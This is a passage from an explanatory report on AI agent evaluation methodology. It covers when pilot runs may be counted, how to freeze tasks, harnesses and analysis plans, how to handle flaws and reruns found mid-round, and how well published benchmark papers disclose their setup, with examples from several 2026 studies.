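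A second pilot of 780 runs used the new cases and tested whether the software could read the agents' final messages. The software could read them in 96.8% of the runs with one scaffold and in all of the runs with the others, which was enough. Huyut kept these runs among the 3,120, as specified beforehand.

Keeping the pilot runs was worthwhile because they made up a quarter of the data, and without them the margins of error would have been about 15% wider. The procedure also avoided the main dangers, since the decision to continue depended on whether the messages were readable, not on which scaffold was ahead, and the hypotheses predated the runs.

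Huyut acknowledges that the first pilot influenced the redesign. This influence matters most for the absolute scores. In the final results, each scaffold averaged between 87.3% and 92.1%, and many failures involved calculating dates, which the redesign had made necessary. Another set of realistic cases might have produced a different failure rate.

The comparison between scaffolds is safer, since the redesign applied to all five. There is also little sign that Huyut adjusted the cases to get the predicted answers. Huyut expected agents that choose their own steps to break step-order rules more often than a fixed procedure, but they almost never did. Huyut also expected that adding a reviewer would make agents refuse more legitimate requests, and it did not.

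Chauhan (2026) kept the pilot out of the totals in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* The study gives an agent measurements from an artificial world whose physical laws may differ slightly from the familiar ones, and the agent has to work out the law from the data. In one such world, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. Chauhan wanted to see whether the agent would find the altered law or fall back on the textbook one.

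Chauhan used a pilot with one run per condition to find faults, test the software that reads the agents' equations and choose which comparisons to repeat. The pilot also suggested that an agent could predict new measurements well with the wrong law, so Chauhan decided to score prediction and discovery of the correct law separately.

Chauhan used new runs to test the distinction between predicting well and finding the right law. Adding the pilot to the totals would have used the same runs to suggest the distinction and to support it. In the 20 new runs with readable answers, the agent predicted well with the wrong law six times and found the right law but predicted badly three times. These numbers are small, but they are independent of the pilot observation that prompted the test.

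Chauhan planned 60 runs for the main evaluation but attempted only 23. Only two of the 30 planned runs with familiar laws finished, too few for a proper comparison with the altered worlds. Pilot runs would have filled some of the gaps, but Chauhan did not count them because they had already influenced the analysis, and so left the main question open.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* allowed a run to be repeated only after a technical failure, so a completed wrong answer stood. Such a rule prevents evaluators from treating an unwelcome result as another pilot run.

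### When keeping pilot runs is defensible

The medical rules and these two studies suggest six conditions for including pilot runs in the result.

| Condition | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Before the pilot, the evaluators write down that its runs will count and under what circumstances they will discard them | Keeping a pilot because it went well |
| The hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis are older than the pilot | Testing an idea on the runs that suggested it |
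| The pilot is a planned part of the full evaluation, with a fair selection of tasks for every agent | Giving extra weight to easy tasks or a favoured agent |
| The decision to continue depends on the procedure or on overall variation, not on which agent leads | Stopping or extending the evaluation to help one side |
| Nothing changes afterwards that could affect an outcome | Combining results from two different tests |
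| Every valid pilot run enters the result, including failures | Selecting the good runs |

The condition about changes needs the most care, because evaluators may disagree about whether a change matters. Moving finished transcripts to another folder should not affect any outcome, but raising the memory limit might, as Anthropic's experiment with Terminal-Bench showed. The rules can list harmless changes and require evaluators to discard the pilot after any other change.

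If a repair affects the outcomes, the evaluators should exclude the whole pilot from the count, even if most of its runs look sound. Otherwise, they would be choosing which runs to keep after seeing the outcomes. The exception is when they wrote a rule beforehand that allows a narrower repair. For instance, the rule could let them replace a broken task and rerun it for every agent, whatever the original scores were.

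When evaluators count a pilot, they can publish the result both with and without it. Suppose two agents differ by 6 points over all runs but by only 1 point without the pilot. The discrepancy between these results may come from luck or an unreported change in procedure, and readers should know that the conclusion depends on the earliest runs. If the two figures are similar, the pilot mainly adds precision.

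## When does the pilot end, and what if a flaw appears later?

A pilot should end when one fixed version of the evaluation has passed checks that the evaluators wrote down beforehand. If they instead stop repairing when the results look reasonable, the scores help to decide which version counts. The passage to the counted round has five steps:

1. Before the pilot, write down the conditions that the evaluation must meet.
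2. Run the pilot, repair what fails and log every change.
3. After the last repair, run all the checks again on the final version.
4. Freeze the tasks, code, limits, rules and analysis, and record the date.
5. Start the counted round, and handle any later flaw under the frozen rules.

### Pass conditions

The conditions for ending the pilot concern the test setup. For example, every reference solution passes, every do-nothing submission fails, every finished run reaches the grader, and the recorded model is the planned one. A condition may also concern overall difficulty, because a test that every agent passes can't distinguish between them, but no condition should depend on which agent is ahead.

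*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) used conditions of this kind. The study tests what happens when a scaffold (the "harness" of the title) drops old parts of a long conversation. In its artificial tasks, an agent learns a fact early on and later has to pick it from ten options. Lencevicius tried two control versions before the main runs. When the scaffold repeated the fact just before the question, the model answered correctly in 160 of 160 runs. When the scaffold withheld the fact, the model was right in 19 of 160 (12%), close to chance and below the preset limit of 20%. The task could therefore be solved only with the fact, and neither result favoured any scaffold.

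Another condition stopped part of the study. Lencevicius wanted to test whether a model does better when the scaffold sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The test makes sense only if the model reasons at the steps that reveal the clues, so the plan required reasoning in at least 10 of 20 calls. The model reasoned in none, and in 6 of 20 on a harder version, so Lencevicius dropped the test. Without the condition, the test could have produced a believable finding of "no effect".

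If the conditions for ending a pilot leave out a necessary check, a flaw can go unnoticed until after publication. Arjmandi (2026) compared scaffolds on the same models in *Harness or Model?* and found after publication that the cost records were wrong. Some software includes reused text in its count of input tokens and some lists it separately, but the study's program treated both kinds of count the same way. As a result, the records overstated the cost of several configurations five- to eightfold. Comparing the calculated cost of a few pilot runs with the provider's bill would probably have revealed the error.

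#### Setting a threshold that a sound harness can meet

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a language model used as a judge returns the same ranking when it gets the same request again. To pass, the judge had to rank ten candidates identically in at least 99 of 100 requests repeated the next day, but only 78 matched. Later tests showed that repeats within the same day agreed only about 80% of the time, so the judge had practically no chance of passing. The two campaigns took 52,988 attempted requests, and a pilot of about a thousand requests would have shown that the threshold was out of reach.

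Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring the relevant quantity in a pilot, then calculating how often a sound and a faulty instrument would pass. A sound one should pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%.

The same calculation works for a harness. Suppose a sound harness loses 1% of runs to temporary network errors, a faulty one loses 10%, and the pilot has 60 independent runs.

| Lost runs allowed | Chance that the sound harness passes | Chance that the faulty harness passes |
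|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 88% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 98% | 5.3% |

Requiring a pilot with no lost runs would reject the sound harness almost half the time, which would tempt evaluators to waive the requirement. Allowing two lost runs meets both targets. Evaluators should still investigate each loss, because two losses with the same cause may point to a fault that affects only one kind of task.

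### Checking again after the last repair

A repair can add a fault or expose one that an earlier failure had hidden. A longer time limit, for example, lets runs continue until they fill the disk. If evaluators repair the harness after a clean pilot, that pilot tested only the previous version. They can easily repeat all the scripted checks, then run at least one real agent in every configuration that the repair could affect.

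Repeating the evaluation and getting a similar score is a poor substitute for these checks. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) began as a search for a better scaffold around a small model. The improvement held up on new data, but an audit then found that the software had been sending the reference answer to the model with every question, including in the repeat, which used the same software.

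Xu and Chen then planted known faults in such a pipeline and tested whether the resulting distortion would reappear in fresh data. It did in 9 of 20 cases, although in 7 of those the design of the test largely determined the size of the distortion. It did not reappear in 4 cases, and the other 7 were inconclusive. A score can therefore be stable even when the pipeline has a serious fault, and only a check aimed at that fault can rule it out.

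### What to freeze

In Arjmandi's study, a dress rehearsal before the counted round covered 14 tasks with each of six combinations of model and scaffold. It showed that a spending limit of $4 per run was too low for tasks from one project, so Arjmandi raised the limit to $8 for the affected configuration. Two agents then each tried all 256 tasks once. Arjmandi used a fixed rule to select 80 tasks for the main round: all 24 that only one agent had solved, 28 that both had solved and 28 that neither had.

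Arjmandi locked this list with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, as Kim did with the plan for the materials study. The hash proves that nobody swapped tasks later, but it does not make the selection representative. Disagreements made up 9% of all the tasks and 30% of the selected ones, so the scores apply only to the selected set.

A useful freeze covers everything that can move an outcome.

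| Item | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and reference answers | The files and their hashes | Someone replaces a task that a favoured agent fails |
| Harness, scaffolds and grader | The exact version of the code and all settings | An update changes some runs but not others |
| Container image | A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents | A new image appears under the same name |
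| Model | The most specific version name, the host and the settings | The provider changes the model behind a general name |
| Limits | Time, tokens, money, memory and number of parallel runs | A generous limit for one agent looks like skill |
| Exclusions and repeats | Which failures allow a repeat, and how many | Evaluators repeat the runs that disappoint them |
| Analysis | The main measure, the comparisons and the treatment of missing results | Evaluators choose the measure that looks best |

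Zhu and Zhang's repeated requests show why the last row matters. Across 100 replies, the judge returned exactly the same ranking in 78% of cases and the same first choice in 95%, and it kept 98.6% of all pairs of candidates in the same order. The plan named the first measure, so Zhu and Zhang reported a failure. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have called the judge almost perfectly stable.

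Runs that reach a time limit need a rule too. A planning document for Arjmandi's study called for counting them as failures, but the study instead graded whatever the agent had written by then. Of 81 runs that the time limit cut off, 22 had already produced a correct patch. The two rules therefore give different scores. Both are reasonable, since the first measures whether the agent finishes and the second measures whether its work is right.

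The frozen folder must contain everything the runs use. Nineteen of Zhu and Zhang's early runs relied on configuration files stored elsewhere, and those files later changed. Nobody can now reconstruct exactly what the runs used, so Zhu and Zhang treat them as exploratory.

A hosted model can't be frozen completely. In the next-day test, 22 of 100 rankings changed even though the requests were identical and the recorded model name stayed the same. Evaluators can still record the model name returned with every reply, and they can alternate between agents during the round so that a change at the provider affects all of them. They also have to check the route the runs actually take. Arjmandi first checked the model's identity on a service's default host, but the study used a different one.

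#### Dates and the decision log

A freeze needs a date that others can trust. A public registry gives better evidence than a file's timestamp, which the file's owner can change. The plan for *Scientific Agents* has a timestamp about 35 minutes before the first main run, but it entered version control only the next morning. Arjmandi's first manuscript stated that the design was registered on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The revised version corrects this. A private project there held some planning documents, and the only date for the scaffold comparison's plan came from the project's own version control.

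A similar lapse had a larger effect on Xu and Chen's fourth study. The study had a public registration, but they did not store the hashes of the exact prompts before the first call of the replication stage. The prompts may well have been the planned ones, but Xu and Chen lacked the promised proof, so they present all the study's results as descriptive.

The decision log records each change with its date, its reason, the runs it affects and, most importantly, which outcomes the evaluators had already seen. Arjmandi logged seven amendments, each before collecting the affected data. One cut the repeats from three to two for some configurations, so the smallest average difference the study could reliably detect rose from 8–10 points to about 12. Readers can judge such a change much better when they know it was made before the scores came in.

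Some parts of the plan can be frozen before the pilot. Lencevicius fixed the hypotheses and thresholds on 1 October 2026, before the first paid run, and filed eight amendments by 18 October. Early freezing keeps pilot results from shaping the hypotheses. Limits and other technical settings are better frozen after the pilot, which is partly meant to test whether they work.

### Hiding scores during the pilot

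Evaluators who know which agent is ahead may look harder for faults that hurt their favourite. *Blind analysis*, a 2015 paper by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, recommended that other fields adopt physicists' remedy for the same problem. A computer disguises the data, for instance by adding a secret number to every measurement or by shuffling labels. The researchers look for errors and settle the analysis before removing the disguise.

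In an agent pilot, the harness can show how many runs started, finished and reached the grader without showing how many passed. The pilot can't be completely blind, because someone has to read transcripts and check verdicts. But those readers can work on single runs with the agents' names removed, while a program keeps the totals hidden. This works less well when readers can recognize an agent by its style.

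In their first two studies, Xu and Chen saw only counts, and no accuracy figures from the main data, until every stage had run. But even counts can reveal a result. One of their questions was whether a setting scores higher mainly because the software can read more of its answers. The pilot showed how many answers were readable under each setting, which indicated the likely direction of the result. After seeing those numbers, they changed the set of main comparisons for this question twice. They made both changes before the freeze and disclosed them. Evaluators should hide any count that is closely related to the outcome.

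Both studies also report lapses. Lencevicius's log for 2 October records that the software displayed the score of one pilot run, the number of game levels the agent had cleared. This probably did little harm, because the pilot runs did not count and no open design decision depended on the score. Xu and Chen's lapse came in the counted part of their first study. Their written rule for judging whether fresh data had reproduced a planted fault could be read in two ways, and they chose one after seeing the outputs. One case counts as a failure under that reading but is inconclusive under the other. They publish the totals for both readings, which show that the choice affected only that case.

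### When a flaw appears during the counted round

The evaluators should first stop launching runs that the flaw might affect, and keep all the records. They then need to find the cause and identify which runs the flaw affected, preferably without looking at the scores. What they do next depends on the cause.

#### Repeat runs because of the cause, never the outcome

The simplest case is a failure that the rules already cover. In Lencevicius's main set of 9,680 runs of the artificial tasks, one run failed because the model provider was temporarily unavailable. Lencevicius repeated it once, as the plan required. Arjmandi allowed at most two repeats, and only for infrastructure failures. These included 71 records spoiled by problems such as an exhausted account, which was the experimenter's fault, not the agents'.

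A rule like this can change scores more than the effect under study does. *Scientific Agents* compared a one-line instruction with a long description of a scientist's profession. On one set of 1,200 questions, provider errors stopped 335 requests with the short instruction but only 14 with the long one. If those errors count as wrong answers, the scores are 54.0% and 71.6%. After reruns of the failed requests, the scores on the questions that every configuration completed were 71.4% and 72.2%. Almost all of the long description's 17.6-point advantage had come from provider errors. The first pair of scores is useful to someone choosing a service, but it is a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

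Following the rule can be uncomfortable. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the agent must discover, Lencevicius's plan allowed a repeat when a run hit the 12-hour limit and the model's replies had been more than twice as slow as in the pilot. One such run had scored 58 out of 100. The repeat was just as slow and scored 18. The plan required counting the repeat. If the choice had been left open, the first run could have been counted instead, for a score 40 points higher.

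A measurement is not flawed just because it is unwelcome. Zhu and Zhang discarded batches with defective requests, but they kept all 22 changed rankings in the next-day test, even though those rankings ended the campaign.

#### Treat all agents alike

A repair for one agent can give it an advantage. When some of Arjmandi's runs ran out of memory, several configurations got larger virtual machines, but the one built on OpenAI's own software kept a smaller one. Arjmandi lists this among the remaining differences between configurations. There is no sign that it changed the result, but giving every configuration the same memory would have ruled that out.

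The programs that restart stuck runs need the same care. In the bioinformatics part of *Scientific Agents*, some tool calls hung without triggering the time limit. An added watchdog program stopped the stuck jobs and restarted them with fresh time and token limits. It restarted 19 jobs, split almost evenly among those given the short instruction (6), a general guide to scientific work (6) and the long description (7).

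The even split is reassuring, but the study did not keep the results of the interrupted attempts. Two checks suggest that the restarts mattered little. In the main analysis, the long description lowered the solve rate by 10.0 points. The drop was still 10.0 points when all the restarted jobs counted as failures, and it was 9.2 points without the first set of runs. Neither check can recover the lost results.

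#### Report the result with and without the correction

If the grader is wrong but the runs are sound, the evaluators can re-grade every run, as they would after a completed round. *Scientific Agents* corrected two bugs in its bioinformatics grader, which changed the difference between the two instructions from −9.4 to −10.0 points. On a climate benchmark, the grader had rejected correct terms because some reference answers ended in a comma. Removing the commas gave credit to 32 more responses and changed the average difference over nine text benchmarks from −0.7 to −0.6 points. The paper reports results with and without the corrections, so readers can see that the corrections did not create the finding.

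In Lencevicius's study, a correction decided a finding. One configuration replaced old parts of the conversation with a summary written by the model. The model sometimes used its whole allowance of 8,192 tokens on reasoning and returned an empty summary, which ended three runs. Lencevicius raised the allowance to 65,536 tokens and, after seeing how far the original run of one game had got, replaced that run. The original scored 71 and the replacement scored 18.

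The study measured how much each part of the scaffolds contributed to the gap between the two. Sending back the model's earlier reasoning accounts for 57% of the gap with the replacement run and 35% with the original. Lencevicius had registered a prediction of at least half, so whether the prediction holds depends on which run is counted.

The fault was real, and the benchmark's maintainers later removed the same limit. But the repair came after part of the outcome was known, and some of the runs in the comparison had used the old limit. Lencevicius reports both figures and calls the finding fragile, and a reader can conclude little more than that. A full-length pilot run of that configuration might have exposed the limit while changing it was still harmless.

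#### Void the round and freeze again

Some flaws can't be fixed by correcting the results. Zhu and Zhang publish a register of everything they excluded, with the reason and what they did next. In one stage, 40 of 80 tasks contained duplicate candidate answers. They voided all 160 generated answers, including those for the unaffected tasks, and started again with new tasks. In a separate stage, they voided another 160 because the fields in their requests were in the wrong order. They then changed only the order and ran the stage again.

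Zhu and Zhang also abandoned two attempts to compare four model providers. The first ended after 238 requests, when one provider's rate limit showed that two assumptions in the plan were false. They froze a new plan. The second attempt ended after 618 requests because a program meant to keep sessions at least two hours apart could not read the new run labels and let a session start after 10.6 minutes. They rewrote the program to refuse anything it could not read, and froze the study again. The third attempt completed all 4,000 requests.

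Voiding a whole batch costs more than removing the visibly damaged part, but it leaves evaluators fewer choices to make. In another session, two copies of the same program wrote to one folder, and 21 test items ended up with conflicting readings. Keeping the rest would have required deciding which readings to trust. Zhu and Zhang voided the whole day and repeated it four days later, which was easy because the requests were cheap. When agent runs cost hundreds of dollars each, evaluators have more reason to write a narrower rule in advance.

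#### Changes that should make no difference

A round can also continue after an interruption if a test shows that nothing relevant changed. Xu and Chen's second study stopped when the account that paid for the computer ran out of money, and it resumed on another machine with the same type of graphics processor. Following a rule in their plan, they repeated 900 earlier calls for each of three models, and every output matched token for token. They kept the completed work and repeated only the evaluation that the shutdown had interrupted. Hosted models rarely give identical outputs, so evaluators who use them would have to compare error rates and other technical measures instead.

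The following table can serve as a starting point for the frozen rules.

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure stopped a run | Repeat it up to a fixed number of times, and count the repeat whatever its score |
| The agent broke, looped or reached a planned limit | Count the run |
| The grader gave wrong verdicts, but the runs are sound | Re-grade all runs of all agents, and report both results |
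| A fault changed what agents saw or could do in known runs | Repeat all those runs, passes and fails, for every agent affected |
| Nobody can tell which runs are affected, or the repair changes the test | Void the round, repeat the checks and freeze again |
| A machine or program changed, supposedly without effect | Repeat a sample of earlier work, and continue only if it matches |

If a case fits none of the rows, the evaluators can describe the flaw and the possible fixes to someone who has not seen the scores, and let that person choose.

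### What published papers disclose

Readers can assess these decisions only if the evaluators publish them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not settle which score to cite.

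Their audit covers the original papers of eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or programming benchmarks. It scores each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas: the version of the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its container image by a digest.

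One auditor scored each paper once, and some scores depended on judgement. For example, SWE-bench got a zero for its scaffold partly because the original paper tested models without one. The averages are therefore rough, but the missing digests and costs are easier to verify. The five areas do not cover whether the evaluators ran a pilot, what it changed or how many runs they repeated.

Missing details can make a pilot hard to interpret, even for the people who ran it. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents, has six pilot records without a test result. It counts them as failures to avoid overstating the score, but the records do not show whether the task, the grader or the agent was responsible for the missing results. The paper recommends linking every run to the exact model, prompt, limits, task, time and grader, and to a hash of the raw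 result.

Publishing such records is largely voluntary. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a common format for describing the software around a model and finds no rule that specifically requires one. Customers could demand such a description by contract, but companies may regard the design of this software as a trade secret. The International Network's advice to start with small runs and label every log is also voluntary.

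A short account of the runs would help, and it need not reveal trade secrets. Arjmandi, for example, planned 800 runs in the main round and reports 891 attempts: 800 first attempts, 70 second and 21 third. The grader returned verdicts on 792 runs. Infrastructure failures prevented verdicts on the other eight, seven of which used the same combination of model and scaffold.
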